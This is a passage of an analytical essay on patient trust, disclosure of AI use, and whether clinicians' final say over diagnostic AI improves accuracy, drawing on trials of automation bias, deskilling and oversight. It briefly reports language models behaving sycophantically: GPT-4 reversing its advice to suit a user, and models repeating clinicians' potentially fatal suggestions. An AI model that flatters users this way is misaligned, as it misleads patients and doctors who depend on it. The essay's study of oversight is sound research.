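A better test holds the effects on health fixed. Suppose three patients get the same correct diagnosis, take the same tablets and recover equally well. Paul distrusts his doctor and spends months worrying. Ruth trusts her doctor, who deserves her trust. Colin also trusts his doctor, but his doctor finds him tedious and would neglect him if a richer patient came along. No richer patient comes along, and Colin never finds out.

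Ruth is better off than Paul, but that could be because she worried less, and Colin worried as little as she did. If Colin is still missing something, then a relationship in which the doctor deserves the patient's trust is worth having for its own sake, and the patient's trusting attitude alone doesn't provide it. People who say that Colin is missing nothing, because nothing went wrong, should probably conclude that trust is valuable only for its effects, including peace of mind.

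A doctor can deserve trust while following a system's diagnosis. The value of Ruth's relationship with her doctor is therefore a good reason to keep a person in the clinic who cares about her, but a weaker reason to have that person make the diagnosis.

It also leaves open how many errors the relationship is worth. Brendan might reasonably stay with Dr Smith even if a stranger across town were slightly more accurate, since people often make such choices for the sake of relationships. A law that made this choice for him and everyone else would be harder to justify.

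### What the law can do to trust

Hall's fullest treatment of trust and law, the 2002 article *Law, medicine, and trust*, uses an approach called "therapeutic jurisprudence", which David Wexler and Bruce Winick developed for mental health law. The aim is to find the legal rules that do patients the most good and fit the actual experience of being ill. Lawyers who start from rights or contracts tend to picture the patient as a healthy, competent adult making an ordinary deal, and Hall thinks this picture leaves out what illness does to people.

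*Ideology and trust*, Hall's reply to a critic, summarises the stances that law can take toward trust. The law can enforce the expectations that come with trust, punish people who violate it, facilitate the psychology of trust, or undermine it. For example, confidentiality rules enforce an expectation, and damages for a breach of confidence punish a violation. Licensing makes it easier to trust a stranger. A rule that made doctors begin every visit by listing their conflicts of interest might undermine trust.

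These stances can conflict. Hall points out that enforcing trust, or punishing its violation, can weaken the psychology it depends on. A patient who has to read three pages of rules about what his doctor must not do may start to wonder what she would do without those rules. Hall therefore wants lawmakers to have detailed evidence about how trust works, and he thinks they may have to soften some formal legal rights.

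A law that gives clinicians the final say over every AI output would build trust if patients feel safer knowing that a doctor has looked at the result. But their actual safety depends on whether the doctor really looks. If she approves hundreds of results an hour, the law encourages patients to trust a review that barely happens.

Predictions about how a law will affect trust can also be wrong. Opponents of physician-assisted death have argued that legalising it would make patients trust their doctors less. Relias Media's *Physician-assisted death doesn’t lesson patient trust* reports that in a telephone survey of 1,117 US adults designed by Hall and colleagues, three times as many people disagreed as agreed that they would trust their own doctor less if it were legal. People may be poor at predicting their own reactions, but the survey is better evidence than a confident guess. A claim that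 patients will lose faith in medicine if AI makes diagnoses needs evidence at least as good.

The health-law professor Gregg Bloche accused Hall of wanting to limit patients' care "by deceit". Bloche feared that doctors would quietly ration treatment while the law helped them keep their patients' confidence. Hall replied that he had never defended deceit, and that Bloche had pieced that position together from Hall's earlier work on markets and from things Hall had left unsaid.

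Hall suggests that trust can set off the body's own healing mechanisms, as a placebo may. He may well be right, but if patients heal because they believe their doctor is on their side, a false belief might work as well as a true one. Bloche's fear therefore applies to anyone who values trust mainly because it heals.

### Undeserved trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, thinks people should aim to trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't, rather than simply to trust more. The practical task is therefore to make doctors and institutions trustworthy, and to give patients good ways of telling which ones are.

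Suppose a hospital discovers that one of its dermatologists, whom patients adore, diagnoses only 65% of moles correctly, compared with 80% for her colleagues. If the hospital aims to preserve trust, it has a reason to keep the figure quiet, since publishing it would upset her patients and might make them doubt the whole department. The patients who trust her most would then continue to suffer most from her mistakes, and she would avoid the consequences of abusing trust she doesn't deserve.

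A policy of promoting trust has other drawbacks even when nobody abuses it. More trusting patients may ask fewer questions, and questions help reveal errors. The policy also offers little to people who have already lost trust. If members of a minority group distrust doctors because doctors treated them badly, they need better treatment, and encouraging them to trust would be insulting.

Trustworthiness isn't sufficient either, because a patient can distrust a good doctor. LaRosa and Danks, in *Impacts on Trust of Healthcare AI*, describe people with bipolar disorder who take lithium and need regular blood tests to check that it hasn't built up to a harmful level. Many find the tests a nuisance. A doctor is right to insist on them, but her patient may conclude that she has the wrong priorities and trust her less. If he then stops seeing her, her trustworthiness doesn't help him. O'Neill's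 aim of well-placed trust allows for this, because it requires both a doctor who deserves trust and a patient who gives it.

The protection view can survive O'Neill's objection if its defenders seek to protect what makes a doctor worth trusting instead of existing trust. A law could, for example, protect confidentiality, honesty and enough time with each patient. This is a much better proposal, but competence also makes a doctor worth trusting, and a doctor who habitually overrules a better source is less competent for it. To reserve diagnosis for the doctor, defenders would have to show that making it herself is part of deserving trust, and O'Neill's argument doesn't show that.

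### Trust as an aim of European policy

Van Kolfschooten writes in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that the European Commission's main objective in proposing a legal framework for AI was to create an "ecosystem of trust". She asks what the Commission means by trust and trustworthiness, whether AI can be trusted at all, and how legal regulation could produce trust. She thinks it will remain unclear whether the EU's policy of "trustworthy AI" gives patients' rights any more protection until someone answers these questions.

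The word "trustworthy" suggests the aim O'Neill would choose. But the Commission also wanted to speed up innovation, and the AI Act that grew out of the proposal lists promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI among its purposes. Companies gain from patients' trust whether or not their software deserves it. Trustworthiness and uptake are usually compatible, because good testing makes software both safer and easier to sell. They conflict when an honest warning would put buyers off, as it might if a company had to disclose that its program misses more cancers on dark skin. A lawmaker who mainly wants uptake then has a reason not to require the warning, even though trustworthiness calls for it.

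The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, approached trust through the doctor-patient relationship. In response to its bioethics committee's call for work on trust, safety and transparency, Mittelstadt (2021) wrote the report *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*. He recommends standards on transparency, bias, confidentiality and clinical efficacy, which he hopes will "help rather than hinder the trusting relationship between doctors and patients". In this part of the report, he treats trust as something that good standards might bring about. Most of these standards would make sense even if nobody cared about trust, because they protect patients from bad software and leaked records.

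Mittelstadt also wants recommendations that keep AI from "unduly" disrupting the doctor-patient relationship. This is closer to the protection view, but how close depends on "unduly", which leaves open how much accuracy should be given up to protect the relationship. He is open to changes in the present arrangement, and thinks people may come to accept new norms of good care in which doctors rely heavily on automated recommendations and spend more time face to face with patients.

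One chapter of the Council of Europe's report *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* describes how software could damage trust without making a wrong diagnosis. Technology that comes between doctor and patient can block emotional signals, and a doctor who looks mainly at data may miss the patient's social and mental state, which a smart watch doesn't record well. The data can also give a "veneer of certainty". Part of this worry is about accuracy, since a doctor who doesn't notice that Brendan is depressed may treat his pain badly. The rest is about whether Brendan feels understood, which accuracy figures don't measure.

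Clinical AI could strengthen or weaken patients' trust in their doctors. LaRosa and Danks think patients come to trust doctors through licensing, the doctor's social role and their own experience of treatment. A system that prevents misdiagnoses should improve patients' experience and so increase their trust. But if the doctor comes to look like a "mere user" of the software, her role may inspire less trust. LaRosa and Danks want regulators to make sure that healthcare AI doesn't harm trust between patients and doctors, but they accept that only evidence can show whether the net effect is good or bad.

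### Whether to tell the patient

The choice between protecting trust and protecting trustworthiness matters when a doctor is deciding whether to tell patients that she uses AI. There is some evidence that patients trust her less if she tells them.

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed more than a thousand US adults made-up advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements didn't mention AI, and others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. People rated the doctors whose advertisements mentioned AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic. The differences were small, but they appeared even when the doctor used AI only for administration.

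These ratings are hard to justify on grounds of accuracy, because using software to book appointments doesn't make a doctor worse at reading scans. But the participants had no information about whether the AI was any good, and an advertisement is an unusual place to learn about it. Brendan might react quite differently if Dr Smith told him that a program had detected something on his scan and showed him what it was.

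Some doctors expect the same reaction. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about a mock-up of an AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. All 19 stressed the importance of keeping patients' trust. One (M1) would rather not let patients know that the tool had helped with a decision, because it might "advertise [that] I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of".

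M1's reasoning makes sense if patients trust a doctor less when she mentions AI, and if that trust is worth protecting even when it means sacrificing something else. But if the aim is for patients to trust doctors who deserve it, silence works against that, because it withholds something patients might use to decide how far to trust a doctor. M1 also seems to fear that patients would conclude she is no better than the computer at choosing drugs. If she is in fact no better, her silence would preserve their mistaken belief that she is.

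One reply that doesn't depend on O'Neill is that patients may find out, and discovering that a doctor hid something could reduce their trust in her more than telling them would have. The risk is probably growing, because many patients now consult AI themselves and may recognise its advice. Several physicians whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed also worried that the tool would record what they clicked, and such a record could surface in a lawsuit. Telling patients because they may find out is sensible advice for M1, but it makes honesty depend on the odds of getting caught. If nobody could find out, someone who cared only about how much patients trust their doctors would still have to recommend concealment.

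Other physicians in the same study wanted to use the tool openly to help explain their reasoning to patients, for instance with a diagram of a trend in the patient's results and a comparison of alternative treatments. Nobody tested whether this would increase trust, but it would at least give patients information to base their trust on.

Hatherley is concerned about trust between patients and doctors, but he denies that doctors have a general duty to disclose their use of AI. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, he finds four arguments for such a duty unconvincing: that patients should know about the risks of these systems, that they can't exercise a right to refuse AI unless they know about it, that the use of AI is material to their decisions, and that their autonomy requires disclosure. He adds that compulsory disclosure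 might harm patients by giving those responsible for misusing a system a way to avoid accountability.

A hospital might misuse disclosure by adding a line about AI to its consent form and later claiming that the patient had accepted whatever the software did. But a law could require disclosure without letting it reduce anyone's liability, so this risk is a stronger objection to badly written disclosure rules than to disclosure itself.

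It is harder to say whether AI is material to a patient's decision, and the Council of Europe chapter includes considerations on both sides. Doctors routinely use charts, models and X-rays without discussing them as part of informed consent, and Hatherley's supporters can ask why software should be different. But a system that interprets a scan and classifies what it finds supplies something like clinical expertise, which may be a different kind of information. Mittelstadt concludes that a system that talks directly to patients should identify itself as artificial, but he calls whether clinicians should always disclose their own use of AI "a more difficult question".

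Hospitals also disagree about whether to tell patients when they use clinical AI. Many treat software that sorts patients by risk as an administrative tool and don't mention it. But according to the same chapter, hospitals in some cases ask patients for explicit consent to a system that identifies people at risk of dying within 48 hours.

A duty to disclose every use of AI seems too broad. A patient gains nothing from learning that software transcribed her doctor's notes accurately, and a long list of programs could hide the one that mattered. But if a dermatologist thought a mole was harmless and changed her mind because of an AI system, the patient should know that before having the mole removed. The patient should also know if the dermatologist is overruling the system, since a diagnosis is less certain when the two disagree.

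Keeping quiet about using AI is also different from lying about it. If a patient asks, "Is that your own opinion?" and the doctor is only repeating the software's, answering "yes" deceives the patient. Someone can accept all of Hatherley's arguments against a general duty to disclose and still condemn that answer.

### Whether patients trust the right advice

Disclosure may help patients less than it could, because experiments give some reason to doubt that their trust follows the evidence once they have it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde gave people identical medical advice and told them that it came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI was involved. Since the advice was equally accurate in each case, only the label could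 explain the difference.

When people judge the text itself, they can make the opposite mistake and trust inaccurate advice. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people without medical training to rate answers to health questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and a language model had written the rest, which physicians had sorted into more and less accurate ones. Participants rated the less accurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the less accurate advice. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the early one used in the study, but that doesn't make people better at recognising the mistakes that remain, and fluent writing may make those mistakes harder to spot.

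In *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, Du, Paluch and colleagues revisit a single case they first reported in 2024, in which the same problem arose. A patient with long-standing neck pain asked GPT-4 for advice while a doctor looked on. GPT-4 suggested painkillers such as ibuprofen, which seemed right to the patient. The doctor said this was wrong, because constant use would make the drug less effective. The patient accepted the explanation and said it had taught him something.

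Du and colleagues warn that nobody checked the doctor's claim about the drug or established what the right treatment was. The patient may therefore have swapped one plausible explanation for another rather than learned to trust the better source. He did have one good reason to be wary of GPT-4: it seemed to reverse its advice to suit what a user wanted to hear.

Access to accurate advice isn't enough to improve people's decisions. Du and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. Those who used one of three language models were no better than the control group at choosing what kind of care to seek, and worse at identifying the relevant condition, although the models did well on their own. People left out necessary information and had trouble using the models' suggestions. The failure was partly due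 to poor communication, so better-placed trust alone might not have fixed it.

Patients' trust in doctors may not follow accuracy closely either. In interviews by Mechanic and Meyer, also described by Du and colleagues, seriously ill people emphasised listening, concern and whether the doctor would stand up for them. They often judged technical skill by reputation and by how the doctor behaved. Those are sensible criteria when patients have nothing better, but a dermatologist with a good manner can still miss many melanomas.

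This is a problem for both views. The tracking view recommends that trust follow measured accuracy, which most patients can't manage without help. The protection view risks protecting trust that patients based on manner, labels and fluent prose. But patients do have good evidence about some things. After 15 years, Brendan knows whether Dr Smith listens to him and whether she has kept her word, but he can't count the diagnoses she missed. A hospital can count them. If it measured the accuracy of its doctors and software and acted on the results, he could go on trusting her for the reasons he has, with less risk that his trust would keep him from getting a correct diagnosis.

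## Whether a clinician's final say makes diagnoses more accurate

People often defend the clinician's final say as a safety check, because the doctor may notice when the software is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical, and perhaps final, safeguard against the risks of AI. This defence is about accuracy, so experiments can test it. If it is right, a doctor who can change a system's output should make fewer errors than the system alone.

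To tell whether a clinician's final say makes diagnoses more accurate, researchers need to compare the accuracy of doctors alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. The MASAI trial doesn't allow this comparison because it didn't test the AI alone.

### Doctors with a language model

An influential early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared physicians with GPT-4, physicians without it, and GPT-4 alone. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders gave marks for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance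 could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

The physicians gained almost nothing from access to an AI that diagnosed better than they did. One suggested reason was that they didn't know how to prompt it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a version of GPT-4 built to need little skill to use. It produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Seventy US physicians tried it on the same kind of cases. They scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary sources. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's summary and 87% according to its results section. Neither workflow's score differed significantly from that of the AI alone.

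*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, and harder cases. Ninety-seven participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, named up to three possible diagnoses for each case.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
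| Customised GPT-4, 2025 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| GPT-5, kidney disease, 2026 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

Scores can't be compared across rows, because the first two trials graded doctors' whole reasoning and the third counted correct diagnoses. But in every row, AI alone scored highest, doctors with AI came second, and doctors without it came last, though the two groups of doctors barely differed in 2024. In the kidney trial, access to GPT-5 closed about half the gap between the doctors and AI alone.

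Studies of other kinds of AI have found similar results. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which an AI system read chest X-rays better than 78% of 227 radiologists on one standard measure. Giving the radiologists its output did not improve their accuracy on average. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

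These results weigh against the claim that the final say catches more errors than it causes, but written cases are a hard test for doctors because somebody else has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and typed them out. On a ward, the doctor does that herself and may notice something that never reaches the software. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review in which language models beat clinicians in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. That figure may be out of date, since reviews include older models. Still, the trials in the table show that a doctor's approval doesn't automatically make a diagnosis more accurate.

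### Google's test of oversight

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested the final say more directly by comparing the same drafts before and after a doctor edited them. The researchers, most of them at Google, built a system called g-AMIE that interviews patients by text chat but must not tell them what is wrong or what to do. It writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reads both, can change anything in them, and decides whether to send the message.

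Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to g-AMIE, to a physician early in their career, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same rule against giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or a program had written each one. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. A separate group of physicians rated the drafts and the edited versions.

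The reviewers' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 cases (21.7%) and better in 4 (6.7%). If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The same reviewers did better with drafts by people, improving the diagnosis in 20% of the physicians' drafts and about 17% of the other group's. Their edits tended to improve both groups' diagnoses overall.

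The obvious explanation is that g-AMIE's drafts left less to correct. An automated grader marked its leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurses and assistants. A senior doctor improves a junior colleague's work because she usually knows more. If she edits the work of a better diagnostician, she will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Vedadi and colleagues based their system on how physicians supervise other staff, and their results give some reason to doubt that this kind of supervision works as well for AI.

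Reviewers' edits did less harm to g-AMIE's management plans, which cover tests and treatment, than to its diagnoses. Reviewers often added an important test or a more urgent level of care, but the independent raters found no significant improvement in the plans either.

Someone who values the safety check could reply that it exists to catch rare and dangerous mistakes, not to raise average quality. The study gives this some support. In one case g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, and one such correction might matter more than several slightly worse lists of diagnoses. Sixty cases are also far too few to measure rare disasters, since a system that made a fatal mistake once in 1,000 cases would probably make none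 in a study of this size.

The study may also have underrated the reviewers. They were new to this way of working, couldn't easily question the patient, and sometimes shortened a note or adapted it for billing, changes the raters had no reason to reward. And Google was testing its own product. A hospital that wants to know whether review helps its patients would have to repeat the comparison with its own doctors.

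### Following wrong advice

A doctor can miss an AI's mistake because she trusts its suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

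This is automation bias, and the effect is alarmingly large, since these radiologists could see the images for themselves. But a system that was wrong about 12 in 40 mammograms would be a poor product, and radiologists who used it for months might learn to doubt it.

Withholding an AI's prediction when it is likely to be wrong might prevent automation bias. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tried this with 259 US clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each needs its own treatment.

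Every clinician treated nine patients on paper, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or a version with a filter, which hid harmful predictions and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The main results cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or the filter had hidden it by mistake.

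Clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. When clinicians saw the AI's wrong predictions, their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as chance. Hiding the predictions and showing a message instead restored only part of the lost accuracy. It also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made, as they missed more conditions that needed treatment than clinicians without AI did.

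That is odd, because the message gave them no information about the patient, and they had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Perhaps they still took the message to mean that the AI had found nothing. For this illness, undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment, so the remedy could do harm while raising accuracy.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which gave the remedy an advantage because a real system would have to guess. On the other hand, everyone treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness may explain some of the fall. The results also leave out the cases in which the AI was right and its prediction was visible, so they don't show whether the AI would help these clinicians overall.

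Wrong advice from a colleague can mislead doctors too. In another experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists and other hospital physicians received advice, some of it wrong, labeled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a summary by the researchers, reports that the wrong advice misled all of the groups, whichever label it carried, and that physicians who weren't radiologists were more easily misled. So replacing the AI with a colleague would not remove the problem, although a colleague can at least answer questions.

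### Rejecting right advice

These experiments might be a reason for doctors to be more sceptical of AI, but more scepticism could also lead them to reject correct diagnoses. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis for 178 answers that doctors had initially got wrong. The doctors corrected 85 of those answers and left 93 wrong.

The doctors were much better at resisting bad advice. Of 69 answers that were initially right, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seem to be all the answers that doctors in that group got right at first, presumably including some where GPT-5 agreed with them. They may therefore have given in to wrong advice at a higher rate than one in 69.

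Rajpurkar's team thinks the radiologists gained nothing from a system better than most of them because they gave its output too little weight, a habit the team calls "automation neglect". A review of 45 studies by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, mentions the same problem in working hospitals. Clinicians there rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes didn't change.

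A doctor who can't tell a system's good advice from its bad advice will show either automation bias (accepting bad advice) or automation neglect (rejecting good advice). Trusting the system more or less will reduce one fault but increase the other, because it changes how often she accepts both kinds of advice. To improve on a system that is more accurate than she is, she has to pick out its mistakes.

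Experience doesn't clearly solve this. In five of the ten studies Jackson and colleagues found on the question, experts followed AI advice less often than other clinicians did, and two studies found them less likely to follow wrong advice. But an expert who is slow to accept advice also misses some good advice. Of 17 studies that compared who gained more accuracy from AI, nine found no clear difference, six found that non-experts gained more and two found that experts did. Missing good advice does harm mainly when an expert wrongly thinks she is better than the software.

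Jackson and colleagues want researchers to aim for "appropriate trust", which is close to calibrated reliance. Yet clinicians in the studies they found had little chance to develop it. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, only one followed clinicians over time, and none included feedback on how well clinicians had used the AI. A dermatologist who never learns which of her overrulings were right is unlikely to get better at them. The experiments may therefore underestimate what clinicians could do with years of feedback, though ordinary practice often doesn't provide that either.

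### When the doctor sways the software

Clinicians also influence conversational AI systems. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models, in 21 versions with different settings, on 61 published hospital cases. Each version diagnosed a case alone, then again after reading a clinician's opinion, with instructions to do its own analysis.

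When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses contained the right one, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone. Some of that gain surely came from copying the list. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The effect ranged from a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to no measurable loss for Google's Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

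The misleading opinions also contained bad suggestions about what to do next. GPT-4o repeated about 78% of the suggestions that independent clinicians had judged potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. The clinicians' opinions were simulated, and real doctors might be less misleading, or mislead less often. Newer models may also be less easily misled, since most of the versions that showed no significant loss used more reasoning.

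This matters for the safety check because a doctor is likely to feel reassured when the software agrees with her. Suppose Dr Smith types that Brendan probably has a trapped nerve and asks for a second opinion. If the program repeats her diagnosis because she typed it, its agreement is no evidence that she is right, and she may stop looking. Lopez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to rerun cases from the 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues. The share of runs in which the model and the doctor shared at least three diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4% when the model was given the doctor's list.

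Some of the damage is easy to prevent. The researchers ran each case 20 times and looked only at suggestions that a model repeated in more than half the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped. A simpler precaution is to run the software before giving it the doctor's opinion.

### Losing the skill to check

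A doctor who uses AI every day may become worse at noticing its mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) looked for this among doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. The study covered over 2,200 procedures by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, according to Becker's ASC Review (*AI use in colonoscopy may reduce clinician skills*).

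The researchers compared procedures done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after, according to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If AI caused the fall, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about six of every 100 patients examined afterwards.

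It is uncertain whether the AI caused this. The study did not assign patients at random, and once a centre has AI, the patients examined without it may differ from earlier ones. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but may not have accounted for every relevant difference. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, gave several reasons not to conclude that AI alone was responsible. According to the press release on Scimex, the researchers stressed the limits of an observational study and called for more research.

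Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully when the AI was off, because they had grown used to it pointing things out. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but a missed growth would be just as bad for the patient.

An expert quoted by the UK's Science Media Centre noted that AI still finds more cancers overall, so one possible response to the study is "who cares". On the tracking view, this is fair as long as the AI is running and works well. The loss matters when the AI breaks down, or when it makes the same mistake in thousands of patients and the doctors who should notice have stopped looking hard. If doctors get worse at catching errors as they use AI, their checks are least reliable in the hospitals that have used it longest, so a hospital that depends on those checks should occasionally test its doctors without AI.

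### Explanations, training and the order of opinions

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help doctors who can't tell good AI advice from bad. Of the 13 studies Jackson and colleagues found, five showed that explanations improved clinicians' performance, six showed no effect and two showed that they made it worse. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians a model's reasoning did not protect them from its biased answers.

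Bentegeac and colleagues report that in a trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians can gain a great deal from AI, but not that the training caused the gain. Two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review examined whether knowing more about AI affects performance, and found that it had no effect or made performance worse.

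Another proposal is to have doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that the AI doesn't shape their first impression. The trial by Everett and colleagues gives little reason to expect this to improve diagnoses. Doctors who gave their opinion first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. Jackson and colleagues found one other study of which should come first, and its results also favoured seeing the AI first.

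That makes sense if the AI is the better diagnostician, because its early influence then helps the doctor. With a worse AI, the result could easily reverse. The two opinions in the trial also weren't fully independent, since the AI had read the doctor's answer before giving its own.

An early judgement may not be careful, either. In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group had the right diagnosis in only 25.4% of answers before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, while doctors without AI were right in 37.2%. Chance may account for some of that difference, but a doctor who expects help soon also has less reason to think hard before it arrives.

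Recording the clinician's judgement first is still useful because it shows what she would have decided alone. Once the true diagnoses are known, the hospital can count how often she was right when she and the software disagreed. Without that record, the hospital can't find out whether her final say is helping.

### Dividing the cases

Hospitals could also stop asking doctors to check every case. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. His team's studies found that AI helped most when it was confident and the clinician wasn't, and that advice the AI was uncertain about did harm. The chest X-ray program that writes its own reports on normal images already divides work roughly this way, as does DERM when it discharges patients with harmless moles.

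Dividing cases between the system and a doctor improves accuracy only if the doctor does better than the system on the cases left to her. The system that is right about 90 moles in 100 might, for example, be confident about 70 of them and right about 97% of those, which would leave 30 on which it is right about 74% of the time. If a dermatologist is right about 80% of those 30, the total rises to about 92. But moles on which the system has low confidence may well be hard for her too. If she is right about only 70% of them, the total falls to about 89, and the clinic would have done better to follow the system on all 100.

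A hospital should therefore hand the software's low-confidence cases to a doctor only if it knows that she diagnoses them more accurately than the software does. It also needs to watch how the handover affects her, since clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues missed more when a message told them that the model had deferred to them. Because no doctor reviews the high-confidence cases, a serious error among them could go unnoticed for a long time. The hospital could check for such errors inexpensively by sending a random sample of those cases to doctors who haven't seen the AI's result.

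Dividing the work also changes what oversight means. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between reviewing single outputs as they appear, monitoring a system's results over many cases, and checking that a hospital is following the rules. Most experiments in this field test a doctor looking at one output, and she often can't tell when it is wrong. Someone who compares 5,000 outputs with the eventual diagnoses can see that a program has started to miss cancers in younger women, even if no single miss looked suspicious at the time.

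Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it. A dermatologist is in that position if she must approve every verdict but has no time to examine the moles and never learns which were cancerous. A hospital that wants her to catch the system's errors could give her that time and the biopsy results, then use the biopsies to check whether she was right when she overruled the system. It might find that she should keep the final say on types of mole that were rare in the system's training data and lose it on common ones.

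## Reasons for a human decision-maker that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose a hospital has run these checks and found that its system diagnoses every kind of mole more accurately alone than with a dermatologist reviewing its diagnoses. Giving her the final say then means fewer correct diagnoses, so anyone who still wants her to have it needs a reason other than accuracy. There are several good reasons to keep a clinician involved, but most of them leave open whether she should be able to overrule the system's diagnosis.

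### When a risk is high enough to act on

A diagnosis doesn't settle what to do. Even if a system correctly estimates a patient's cancer risk at 8%, somebody still has to decide whether that risk justifies a biopsy.

The usual tool for such decisions is the threshold model, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit to Pauker and Kassirer. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, compared with leaving them untreated. Let *H* be the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. The benefit is larger than the harm when

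*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

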